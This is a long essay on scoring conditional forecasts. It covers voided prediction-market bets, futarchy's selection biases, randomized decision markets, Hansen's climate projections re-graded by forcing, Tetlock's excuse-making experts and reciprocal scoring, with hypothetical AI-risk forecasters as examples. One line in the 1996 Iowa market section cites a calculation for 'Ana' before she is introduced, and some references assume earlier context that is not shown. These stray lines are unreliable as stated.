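In *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a trader describes a Manifold market on whether Harris would win if she picked Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, as her running mate. Few people had bet on Whitmer, who had said she didn't want the job, and someone had pushed the price down to 38%. The trader spent 140 mana, worth 14 to 20 cents, to raise it to 44%, Harris's overall chance of winning. Harris was very unlikely to pick Whitmer, so the trader expected the bet to be cancelled and all but about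 3 mana in fees to be refunded. While the 140 mana was still keeping the price up, Manifold's politics newsletter gave Whitmer four paragraphs and cited the market as evidence that she was a viable candidate.

The trader had moved the price toward a sensible number, but someone who wanted to promote Whitmer could have moved it further for a few more mana. Other traders would have had no financial reason to correct it. Suppose you buy at 38% and believe the true figure is 44%. You expect to gain 6/38 of your stake, or about 16%, but only if Harris picks Whitmer. If fees take 2% of your stake either way, you can expect a profit only if the chance that Harris picks her is above about one in eight. For a candidate everyone has ruled out, every trade loses money on average, so the price reflects the views of people who don't mind a small loss.

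Prices were questionable even for the serious contenders. The election forecaster Nate Silver argued that choosing Josh Shapiro over Tim Walz could not plausibly change Harris's chances by 13 percentage points. The trader later regretted some of the article's tone, but thought it should have put more emphasis on the danger that cheap manipulation could influence the decision.

These problems are milder when the condition has a fair chance of occurring, as with "if the Republicans win the presidency", but traders still can't use their money elsewhere while it is tied up in a bet. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, gives the example of a market on whether there will be a war by 2030, conditional on one of two equally matched candidates winning. The price is 50%, a trader thinks it should be 80%, and a savings account pays 4% a year. The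 newsletter concludes that the bet isn't worth making, which is slightly too strong. Over five years, the trader should expect to earn 30% from the bet, counting the half of cases that end in a refund, and 22% from the savings account. But if the trader thought the right price was 70%, the expected return on the bet would be only 20%. An error of 20 points could therefore persist for years in a market full of competent traders.

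### Betting on "X and Y"

A market can avoid refunds by selling contracts that pay only if both the condition and the outcome occur. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, did this for the 1996 US presidential election. Its *IEM Prospectus 1996 Presidential Election Vote-Share Market* (1996) describes a pair of contracts for each possible Republican nominee. In Bob Dole's pair, one contract paid a dollar times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and the other paid a dollar times the Democratic share. If the Republicans nominated someone else, both contracts expired worthless.

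Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, explain how to read the prices. The two vote shares add up to 100%, so a pair of contracts, one for each party, pays one dollar if Dole is nominated and nothing otherwise. The pair's total price is therefore the market's estimate of his chance of being nominated. With invented prices of 27 cents for the Republican contract and 33 cents for the Democratic one, that chance is 60%, and Dole's expected vote share if nominated is 27/60, or 45%. The same division gave Ana 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7. Berg and Rietz conclude that, before nominating Dole, Republicans could have seen from the real prices that he was a weak candidate.

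Bailey recommends a similar design for choosing between two options, with four linked shares: A with a good result, A with a bad result, B with a good result and B with a bad result. Traders can still make a bet on A that is called off if B is chosen, by also buying enough of both B shares to get their money back. They can sell any part of their holding at any time, and the platform never has to reclaim a profit.

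But if the condition is unlikely, the prices become tiny. Suppose Harris had a 5% chance of picking a certain running mate, and a 44% chance of winning if she did. A ticket that pays $1 if both happen would be worth 2.2 cents. If her chance of winning with that running mate were only 38%, it would be worth 1.9 cents. A trader who thinks 1.9 cents is right but sees a price of 2.2 has to put up 97.8 cents to bet against the ticket, for an expected profit of 0.3 cents. A savings account that pays 4% would earn more in a month. So the error persists, and dividing by 0.05 to get the conditional probability magnifies it. An error of half a cent in the ticket's price shifts that probability by ten percentage points.

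Bailey acknowledges that trading may dwindle or stop for options that nobody expects. There may also be too few traders to cover all the conditional questions. Hanson notes in *Conditional Markets* that N events produce roughly N² possible conditional questions. A site with 100 ordinary questions could therefore list nearly 10,000 conditional ones, most of which would attract hardly any traders.

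### What follows X and what X causes

Even with plenty of traders, the price of a called-off bet estimates how likely Y is in the cases where X occurs. That can differ greatly from how likely Y would be if someone made X occur, which statisticians write as P(Y|do(X)). People deciding whether to do X need the second probability.

Suppose a regulator can pause the release of an AI model. The regulator has some private information about whether the model is dangerous, and the public has only these estimates:

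| | Model is dangerous (20% chance) | Model is safe (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regulator pauses it | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of harm if paused | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of harm if released | 50% | 2% |

A pause reduces the risk in both columns. But the regulator mostly pauses dangerous models, so 69% of paused models are dangerous, compared with 3% of released ones. The chance of harm is therefore 21% given a pause and 3% given a release. Even if a market estimated both figures perfectly, a careless reader would conclude that pauses cause harm. Measuring the effect of a pause requires comparing the same mix of models under both policies. Pausing every model would give a 7% chance of harm, and releasing every model 12%.

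The right probability depends on the purpose of the forecast. Ana treats the evaluator's finding as evidence of danger. She doesn't think publishing it would cause the harm, so the ordinary P(Y|X) is the right number for her, and a called-off bet would reward her for stating it. Someone who says "if we pause this model, harm will become less likely" is making a claim about what the pause would cause. A grader who scores that forecast only when a pause occurs will still reward the ordinary conditional probability, which is a different number from the one the claim is about.

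Berg and Rietz's other example from 1996 shows how hard it can be to tell a causal effect from a correlation in real data. In the fall of 1995, Bill Clinton's price tended to fall when the chance that Republicans would nominate Colin Powell rose. Clinton's price jumped on the day Powell announced he would not run. Berg and Rietz infer that Powell would have been a strong opponent. The jump is good evidence of a causal effect, since Powell's announcement was the obvious news that day. The earlier pattern is weaker evidence, because bad news for Clinton could have encouraged Powell to run. The estimated link was also small, with a rise in Powell's chance of nomination from zero to 100% associated with a drop of only about four percentage points in Clinton's chances.

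### When the price decides whether the bet counts

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use conditional markets to make decisions. A company might compare the expected share price if it fires its chief executive with the expected price if it doesn't, and choose the option with the higher price. He calls the use of this method in government "futarchy". Whether a bet's condition is met then depends on the forecasts, because the company never tries the option with the lower price, and bets on that option are refunded.

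The blogger Dynomight argues that refunding these bets distorts prices, and illustrates this with coins. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You would normally pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. Now suppose a machine will first measure the coin, and you will get your money back unless its true chance of heads is above 50%. Your 40% might reflect an even chance that the coin's true chance of heads is 20% or 60%. The bet goes ahead only if it is 60%, so it makes sense to pay up to 60 cents for the ticket, even though your overall estimate is 40%. A market can have the same effect as the machine if other traders may learn more about the coin and the bet goes ahead only when their final price is high enough.

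The distortion can also rank the worse of two options higher. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of being made to always land heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice given what traders know now. But if they may learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a ticket on B is more attractive. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the ticket will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

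Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold. The truth about coin B was due to come out 24 hours before the market closed. The newsletter reports that traders soon pushed coin B's price up to about 90%. They understood the odds, and bidding up the price was their best response to the refund rule.

Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can solve the problem, as long as a low final price always cancels the bet. Two traders might both expect an even chance that the coin will be flipped, and a 60% chance of heads if it is. They disagree only about the cases in which nobody flips it. One thinks the coin would have a 20% chance of heads in those cases, which makes 40% overall, and the other thinks it would have a 50% chance, which makes 55% overall. Whatever the payout formula, both traders expect the same winnings at every price, because the cases they disagree about always end in a refund.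 They will therefore bid the same amount, so no formula can get both to reveal their true overall estimates.

Defenders of these markets have a good answer to part of this problem. A trader whose own purchase would push the price over the threshold can't treat the crossing as a sign that others know something, so it would be foolish to overpay. The traders who determine the final choice therefore have more reason to be honest than those who trade early. A market also only needs to rank the options correctly, which is easier than estimating each one accurately. But the coin example shows that the ranking can be wrong too, at least until the information arrives.

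### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in the coin examples are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He blames the bias on the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information comes out, and someone then uses it to decide. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were accurate by the close, once everyone knew the truth about coin B.

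Dynomight's second version makes the closing time unpredictable. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and the same chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth is known. Until one of these happens, a ticket on B has a 59% chance of winning and about a 20% chance of being refunded because traders learn that the coin always lands tails. Its fair price is the chance of winning divided by the chance of no refund, 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes before the truth is known, the organizers will therefore flip coin B, although coin A is better.

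The loss here is only one percentage point, but the same timing could produce a much worse choice. A trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would have a fair price of about 62 cents, which is still higher than coin A's.

Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options, so that no new information comes out between the price and the decision. He also recommends announcing the decision time clearly and letting people with inside information trade. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a company whose board knows more than the traders, so that prices favor keeping the chief executive even though the traders' own information supports a firing. Hanson designed that case to be as bad as possible, and he thinks such reversals are rare.

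*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this. The essay imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm the economy. Traders may think that a market would approve the bull only if the economy were strong. They will then pay more for bets conditional on approval, which makes approval more likely. The relevant information is spread among the traders, so this can happen without an outsider holding a secret. The example depends on a shared belief about what approval means, and the essay accepts that the opposite belief would be just as self-fulfilling. That makes it hard to say how often markets would go wrong in this way, or in which direction.

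Evidence from working markets is thin. The essay cites a study of internal markets at Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that employees took Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign of hidden merit. But the study's own explanation is that some of these features were never shown to customers, and that Ford may have voided the bets on them instead of counting them as losses. Traders who expected refunds would have had little reason to push those prices down, so the results may reflect voided bets more than hidden information.

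### Choosing at random

Researchers on decision markets have a fix that works in theory. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, starts from the problem that only forecasts about the chosen action can be checked, so a forecaster can gain more from some actions than from others.

Suppose a ministry will fund whichever of two programs has the higher forecast chance of success. The current forecasts are 0.4 for program A and 0.7 for program B. An expert agrees about B but knows that A's true chance is 0.6. The ministry pays her according to how much she improves the Brier score of the forecast for the program it funds. If she reports honestly, the ministry funds B and she earns nothing, because she didn't change B's forecast. But she can report 0.6 for A and 0.59 for B. The ministry then funds A, the worse program, and her correction from 0.4 to 0.6 earns her an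 expected 0.04. The ministry never scores her false forecast for B, because it doesn't fund B.

The repair has two parts. The ministry chooses at random, giving every program some chance of being funded, although it can make the chance much higher for the program that looks best. It then divides each score by the chance of the choice it made. If s is the ordinary score for a program and φ is the chance of funding that program, the expected contribution to the forecaster's total is

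φ × (s / φ) = s

The chance of funding cancels out of the expert's expected score. Suppose the ministry gives the leading program a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. If the expert is honest, A has a 5% chance, and her score for it is multiplied by 20. She expects 0.05 × 20 × 0.04 = 0.04 from her knowledge of A, just as she would if the ministry were certain to fund it. Honesty is now her best policy, because understating B no longer gains her anything and lowers her expected score by (0.7 − 0.59)² = 0.012.

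Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn this into a market. As in the Iowa contracts, traders get no refund if their option isn't chosen, but a winning share pays 1/φ dollars instead of $1. A share on a program with a 5% chance of funding pays $20 if the ministry funds the program and it succeeds. Its fair price is therefore the program's chance of success, which avoids the problem of tiny prices.

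This means the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and must actually carry it out, because forecasters have to trust that every option has a chance. In the ministry's case, a 5% chance of funding A lowers the overall chance of success from 0.7 to 0.695, which is tolerable. The stakes also grow as an option's chance of being chosen shrinks. If an option has a 1% chance, a forecaster earns nothing from it 99 times out of 100 and faces a hundredfold gain or loss the other time. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average winnings, which few people would at those stakes.

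Hanson thinks random decisions would be very effective but seem expensive, so he suggests that an organization randomly reject just 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. That should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the prices of bets on what happens with one might still be biased. The essay on the bronze bull argues that so little randomness would barely help. If a strong economy would lead to approval 90% of the time, deciding 5% of cases by a coin flip lowers that only to 88%.

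The essay also considers a market that settles only the 1% of bets decided by a coin flip and refunds the rest. A bad contractor could bid up its own price, win the contract about 79% of the time, and risk its money only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk roughly 160 times the contract's value. This is a strong objection to random settlement at ordinary stakes, but a weaker one to the full repair, where a bet that counts one time in 200 has stakes 200 times as large. Those stakes would restore the manipulator's expected loss to its normal size, but honest traders would need enough money to take the other side.

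In *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (2014), Chen and the same colleagues show that a decision-maker can get advice without any random choice. The decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an action, and sets the reward so that the expert has an incentive to name the best one. This helps someone who has to make a decision, but it doesn't give a grader a probability to score for each option.

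This applies only when somebody controls the condition. No one can decide at random whether an outside evaluator will find a dangerous capability in an AI model, so the repair doesn't help with Ana's forecast. Where a regulator or developer does control the condition, they could hardly release a suspect model one time in twenty so that forecasters can be graded.

### Warnings that prevent their own condition

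The proof that voiding is proper assumes that forecasters can't influence the condition, but people who warn publicly about AI are often trying to influence it. Suppose Ana tells a developer, "If you release this model without further safeguards, there is a 70% chance of serious harm." The developer believes her and adds the safeguards. Her warning has prevented the condition from being met, so a grader who voids unmet conditions records no score for her forecast.

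The more people trust Ana, the fewer of her forecasts will be graded. If developers would have gone ahead in 10 of 20 cases without her warnings but go ahead in only one after hearing them, she gets one grade, while an unreliable forecaster whom everyone ignores would get ten.

The grades that remain can also be misleading. Suppose Ana issues 100 such warnings and her 70% is exactly right, so that harm would follow in 70 cases if nobody acted. Developers have some knowledge of their own. They heed 90% of the warnings that would have come true and 50% of the others:

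| | Harm would follow | Harm would not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 70 | 30 |
| Warnings heeded, so voided | 63 | 15 |
| Warnings ignored, so graded | 7 | 15 |

Harm follows in only 7 of the 22 cases that the grader can score, or 32%. Ana's average Brier score is 0.36. It would have been 0.21 if developers had ignored all her warnings. Although she was right about the danger every time, she looks badly overconfident.

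Voiding gives Ana a reason to report 0.32 instead of 0.7. The lower figure is the correct probability of harm in the cases where a developer hears the warning and goes ahead anyway. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk across all 100 cases, which is 0.7. If Ana reports 0.32 to protect her record, some developers will take it as the risk of going ahead and skip the safeguards.

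An alarmist can exploit the same rule. Someone who gives a probability of 0.99 for every model may frighten developers into acting every time. If so, the condition never occurs, and the alarmist has no scored forecasts, just like a careful forecaster whose warnings were all heeded.

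## Can later evidence earn credit for a forecast whose condition failed?

A grader needs evidence other than the outcome to tell an alarmist from a careful forecaster when neither one's condition occurred. Climate scientists have the most experience with this problem. They project warming for assumed paths of greenhouse gas emissions, and the world never follows any of those paths exactly, so a grader who required conditions to be met exactly would have to void every climate projection.

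### Hansen's projections of 1988

In 1988, James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues projected global temperatures for three emissions paths. They expected Scenario A to prove too high eventually, and Scenario C assumed drastic emissions cuts. They called Scenario B, which lay between them, "perhaps the most plausible of the three". The projections featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. Thirty years later, critics compared them with the temperature record, and Scenario B had overestimated the warming since 1988 by about 54%.

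*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of such errors came from the climate models and how much from the assumed emissions. A projection combines an estimate of forcing, which is how far greenhouse gases and other influences will shift the Earth's energy balance in watts per square meter, with an estimate of how much the Earth will warm for a given amount of forcing. The warming estimate is a matter of climate physics, but forcing depends on population, technology and politics, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. McKitrick (2020), an economist who has often criticized climate models, divides projections the same way and also treats the emissions forecasts as external to the model.

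Hausfather and colleagues graded each projection twice. They compared its warming over time with the observed warming, as critics usually do. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they multiplied by 3.7, the forcing that comes from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose a projection has forcing rising by 1 watt per square meter and temperature by 0.6°C, but forcing rises by only 0.5 and temperature by 0.3°C. The projection predicted twice as much warming as occurred by that date, but it got the ratio of warming to forcing exactly right, since both sets of figures imply 2.2°C of warming from a doubling of CO2. To grade it this way, the grader only needs to know what the model implies for the path the world actually took. The counterfactual reading of "if" would require working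 out what would have happened on the assumed path.

In Hansen's Scenario B, forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by the forcing ratio of 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Part of that excess may be an artifact, because modeled warming uses air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which makes the models' warming look several percent too high. Hausfather and colleagues found Scenario B consistent with observations once they allowed for the difference in forcing.

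"Consistent" is a lenient standard here, because it requires only that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between model and observations include zero, and uncertainty about past forcing widens that interval. The rough division, however, suggests that Hansen's model ran somewhat warm and that his emissions path accounts for a little over half of the error.

Ten of the 17 projections in the main analysis passed when judged by date, and 14 passed when judged by forcing. The totals conceal movement in both directions:

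| Judged by date | Judged by forcing | Number of projections |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 9 |
| Fail | Pass | 5, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B |
| Pass | Fail | 1 |
| Fail | Fail | 2, including Hansen's Scenario C |

The projection that went from pass to fail came from a 1970 paper by J. Murray Mitchell. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than forecasting no change. Mitchell's scored 0.91 by date, among the best, but only 0.41 by forcing. Several models of the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which probably made them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was somewhat low. The two errors roughly canceled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

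The adjustment raised eight of the 17 skill scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. The average was 0.69 with and without it. This is the best reason to trust the exercise, because an adjustment that merely excused climate modelers would have raised the scores overall. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, links to the data and code, so skeptics can repeat the calculation.

The method works poorly for Hansen's Scenario C, which projected too little warming over time but too much per unit of forcing. Forcing in that scenario stays roughly constant after 2000, but the planet keeps warming for a while because the oceans take time to warm. Dividing the warming by the forcing therefore exaggerates the model's sensitivity. The adjustment assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is reasonable only for forcing paths that resemble the real one.

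### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks publish forecasts of inflation and economic growth that assume a certain path for their own interest rate. These forecasts often assume the rate won't change, even when the bank expects to change it. Most studies before Faust and Wright (2006) ignored the assumption and graded the forecasts as if they were unconditional. Their paper, *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, presents tests that account for the assumption and applies them to 85 forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff and 22 by the Bank of England.

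The tests look for wasted information. If someone could have predicted a bank's errors from facts the bank already had, it didn't use those facts well. Faust and Wright divide the error into three parts:

forecast error = wasted information + effect of the assumed interest rate + unforeseeable events

The middle part depends on how far the assumed rate was from the one the bank expected, and on how strongly the bank thought interest rates affect the economy. After a grader estimates and removes this part, any error that is still predictable counts against the bank.

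But banks rarely publish the rate they really expect. One version of the test infers it from the prices of interest-rate futures, contracts that let traders bet on future rates. This assumes that the traders and the bank expect the same rate. Another uses the rates that followed, with a statistical technique to separate what the bank could have foreseen from what it couldn't.

Using the futures prices, Faust and Wright found evidence that both banks had not used all the information available to them, and adjusting for the condition sometimes strengthened that evidence. In one test of the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts for three quarters ahead, the ordinary method found a pattern in the errors that would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With the adjustment, the figure fell to about 1%. The assumed interest rates had added noise, and removing it made the remaining errors easier to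 detect, though they may have been small.

Without the assumption about futures prices, the evidence against the Federal Reserve became much weaker and the evidence against the Bank of England disappeared. This doesn't show that the Bank of England forecast well, since 22 forecasts are too few for a test with so many unknowns. In the published version of the paper, Faust and Wright (2008) conclude that poor forecasting may go undetected for longer when banks publish conditional forecasts instead of saying what they expect to happen.

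The Bank of England's forecasts assumed a constant interest rate, yet they tended to show inflation returning to its target within two years. Taken literally, this meant the bank never expected to need a rate change to hit its target, although it changed rates often. Even without comparing the forecasts with outcomes, economists who noticed this doubted that the forecasts followed from the assumption of a constant rate.

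Grading is simpler if the forecaster uses an explicit model that others can run. *Evaluating conditional forecasts from vector autoregressions* tests models that predict several economic series from one another's past values. It supplies the actual later values of some series and checks the forecasts of the others. For example, a grader can give the model the actual interest rates for the next two quarters and compare its inflation forecast with what happened. The error then can't come from a wrong guess about interest rates.

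### Would this work for AI forecasts?

The climate scientists could re-grade Hansen's projections because his model linked warming to any path of forcing, not only the three he chose. Forcing is also a matter of degree, so they could measure how far the real path was from Scenario B. Researchers later estimated the real forcing from evidence that didn't depend on his projections.

A forecast about computing power might meet the same requirements. Suppose a forecaster called Dan says that if developers use ten times as much computing power to train their largest model by a set date, the best score on a certain benchmark will rise from 40% to 60%. He also publishes the rule behind the forecast, which is that each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. Computing power then grows only fourfold. The condition has failed, but Dan's rule still gives a prediction:

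40 + 20 × log₁₀(4) = 52%

A best score of 51% would support his rule, and a score of 70% would count against it.

In practice the grader would face the same problems as the climate scientists. Developers often keep the computing power behind their models secret. If outside estimates of the increase range from twofold to eightfold, Dan's rule is compatible with any score from 46% to 58%, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Scores also rise for other reasons, such as better algorithms or training data that include the benchmark's questions. If Dan ignored those reasons, he could be right by luck, as Mitchell was.

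The shape of the rule matters too. A straight line can't hold forever, because no score can exceed 100%. For a fourfold increase, the line and an S-shaped curve through the same two points, 40% and 60%, both give about 52%. For a thousandfold increase, the line gives 100% and the curve about 88%. The grader can therefore judge Dan fairly if computing power falls somewhat short of his condition. If it goes far beyond the condition, the grader can judge him fairly only if he said in advance which shape he meant.

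Dan could also state probabilities for several levels of computing power. Say he gives the best score a 30% chance of passing half marks if computing power doubles, 60% if it quadruples and 85% if it grows tenfold. If it quadruples, the grader scores the 60%. If the best score then passes half marks, Dan's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. He has a reason to be honest about every level he considers possible, since he doesn't know which one will be scored. But a fourfold increase leaves the 85% untested. The result is evidence about the 85% only if Dan derived both numbers from one rule. If he picked each number separately, he could have been careful only about the levels he thought likely.

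Ana's forecast doesn't meet these requirements. Her condition is that an evaluator publishes a finding, which either happens or doesn't. She never said what a weaker finding would imply, and there is no accepted model for converting capability test results into a probability of catastrophe. A grader could ask other forecasters whether her 0.7 was reasonable, but their opinions aren't evidence of what a finding leads to.

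Even a published rule would help little, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the evaluator reports a partial capability, for which Ana's rule would give harm a probability of 0.15 and Ben's would give 0.2. If no harm follows, Ana had given that result a probability of 0.85 and Ben 0.8, so it favors her by a ratio of only 1.06. About 50 independent results like this would be needed to favor her by 20 to 1. Climate scientists get a new temperature every year, and each one helps them estimate the strength of the link. Years without a catastrophe are much less informative, since Ana and Ben both expected most of them.

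A grader can sometimes do better by testing the forecaster's reasons. If Ana expects harm because she thinks developers' safeguards are easy to defeat, researchers can try to defeat them. That would show whether one step in her argument is sound, but not whether 0.7 was the right forecast, because the other steps might fail.

### "The conditions were never met"

Hansen's defenders say his model was sound but the world didn't follow the path he assumed. Many people whose forecasts fail offer the same kind of excuse, and most have no published model to support it.

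According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk (2007), the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in such excuses in the 1980s, when he watched political advisers explain away wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither group seemed to learn much from the outcome. Tetlock later saw the same pattern among experts on the Iraq War, who said that events had almost gone their way or that their mistake had been "the right mistake to make".

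Tetlock studied this more systematically in work he began publishing in 1998. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (Tetlock, 2002) describes two sets of studies of specialists in world politics. In one, he collected their conditional forecasts of real events and recorded how they reacted when events seemed to prove them right or wrong. In the other, he asked them how history might have gone differently and compared their answers with their general outlook.

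In the 1998 studies, the specialists tended to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course when this would have undermined their favored theory. They were much more willing to accept that something had nearly happened when they had forecast it. Both tendencies were stronger in people with a high need for closure, meaning they want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity. The 2002 chapter also links a high need for closure to overconfidence and to clinging to a belief after the evidence turns against it.

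Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) sets out a longer list of what he calls belief-system defenses. These are some of them, with invented examples from AI:

| Defense | What a forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions were never met | "The government passed the law I described, but never really enforced it." |
| An outside shock intervened | "I was right until the chip shortage." |
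| It almost happened | "One more failed safeguard and we would have had a disaster." |
| Only the timing was wrong | "It will happen, just not by 2027." |
| It was the right mistake | "It was better to warn too strongly than too weakly." |
| The unlikely happened | "I said 90%, not 100%." |

The first defense in the table causes the most trouble for if-then forecasts because it is nearly always available. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that a claim like "all else equal, if we do this, that might happen" is hard to refute, since all else is never equal outside a laboratory. Exact criteria make this defense much harder to use. Ana can't argue about whether the evaluator published a finding, but someone who made a forecast about "serious regulation" can argue for years about whether it happened.

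A forecaster can use that freedom to improve their score. Suppose someone makes 20 forecasts of 70% with loosely worded conditions, and the forecasts produce ten successes and ten failures. In four of the successes and four of the failures, the wording leaves room to argue that the condition was never met. If the forecaster argues this only for the failures, four of them are removed and the record becomes ten successes out of 16. The average Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.24. Someone who said 50% every time and accepted every result would have scored 0.25, so the selective objections make the worse forecaster look slightly better. A resolver who applied the same reading of the conditions to every case would also remove four successes, and the score would return to 0.29.

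Tetlock's experts rated the likelihood of three possible results for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. He also measured how far they changed their minds afterwards. Before an event, an expert can state how confident they are in their own theory, how likely the event is if the theory is right, and how likely it is if a rival theory is right. Those numbers determine how much their confidence should change. For example, say an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives an event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event occurs, the expert's confidence should fall to

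(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after surprises the foxes made about 59% of the change their own earlier numbers implied, while the hedgehogs made 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up about 66% confident and a typical hedgehog about 76%.

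These figures don't prove that the hedgehogs were unreasonable. If a forecast's conditions really weren't met, the outcome is weak evidence about the theory, and the right change in belief may be close to zero. Tetlock accepts that a defense is sometimes correct, and his 2002 chapter separates whether the defenses are rational from how often experts use them. In his book he also adjusted the experts' scores to allow for some of their excuses. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that allowing for near misses and "right mistakes" did not close the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes, so even if some of the excuses were good, they don't fully explain why the hedgehogs did worse.

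### When the credit is legitimate

To distinguish Hansen's case from a hedgehog's excuse, a grader should ask whether someone set the rule for adjusting the grade before knowing the result, and whether the rule could have lowered the grade. The grader can't distinguish them by wording, since both amount to "my condition didn't come true".

The climate study meets only half of this test. Its rule could lower grades, and Mitchell's projection no longer passed under it. But Hausfather and colleagues chose the rule decades after most of the projections were made, when everyone knew that Hansen's Scenario B had projected too much warming. One of them, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model. Still, other researchers had already used the ratio of warming to forcing for different purposes, and Hausfather and colleagues applied it to all 17 projections and published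 both sets of grades. The results are good evidence for the models, though they would be stronger if the rule had been published in 1988.

By their numbers, a grader who waited for the results and then judged each projection by whichever method suited it better would pass 15 of the 17. The average skill score would rise from 0.69 to about 0.8, although the models would be no more accurate.

Dan would pass the test if he published his rule before anyone knew how much computing power developers would use. The experts who told Tetlock that they were almost right would fail it, because they chose their excuse after the event and probably wouldn't have told him that a correct forecast had almost been wrong.

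Ana can't repair her old forecast, but she can add a second forecast to her next one for the case where the condition fails. Suppose she warns a developer against releasing a model without safeguards. She could also forecast a 70% chance that, if the developer listens, the safeguards will block at least ten serious attempts at misuse in the first year. If developers heed ten such warnings and the logs show at least ten blocked attempts in seven of those cases, her average Brier score on the second forecasts is 0.21. An alarmist who said 99% every time would get 0.29. The logs can't confirm that harm would have followed without the safeguards, but the grader can use them to tell the two forecasters apart even though neither one's original condition occurred.

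## Can other forecasters' judgments replace the missing outcome?

If the evaluator never publishes its finding, a grader can't use the outcome to judge whether Ana's 0.7 was a good forecast. But as soon as Ana gives the forecast, the grader can compare it with what other forecasters say or with her own answers to related questions.

### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure for this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Both teams answer the same questions, and the closer a person's answer is to the other team's median, the bigger the prize.

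If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, a forecaster who reports q expects to lose

(q − m)² + v

where m is the median she expects and v measures her uncertainty about it. She can't change v, so her best report is m. If she thinks that careful people with the same evidence would agree with her, m is simply what she believes.

Scoring a forecast against another team's estimate gives the same penalty whether or not the condition occurs. If a forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, and the condition has a 2% chance of occurring, she expects to lose only 0.0008 points under a grader who voids unmet conditions. If she is scored against a team she expects to say 0.7, she expects to lose 0.04. The method also protects people whose warnings work. If Ana persuades a developer not to release a model, her forecast is still scored against the other team's estimate of the danger, so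 she has no reason to distort it for the sake of her record.

Forecasting with little or no effort can also be a stable result. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. The careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the work, and if they all expect careful people to reach the same conclusion. That is a lot to expect on AI risk, where well-informed people disagree widely.

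Forecasters also have a reason to ignore what the other team doesn't know. If confidential test results raise Ana's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, but she doubts that the other team has seen them, she should report something close to 0.5. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. A large team is therefore likely to find an obscure article, but its size doesn't help with secrets inside an AI company.

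A June 2021 experiment tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, Covid cases and the temperature in New York. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another could win the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random. The main measure of error sets the control group's average at zero, and lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did somewhat better than the group rewarded for matching the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51).

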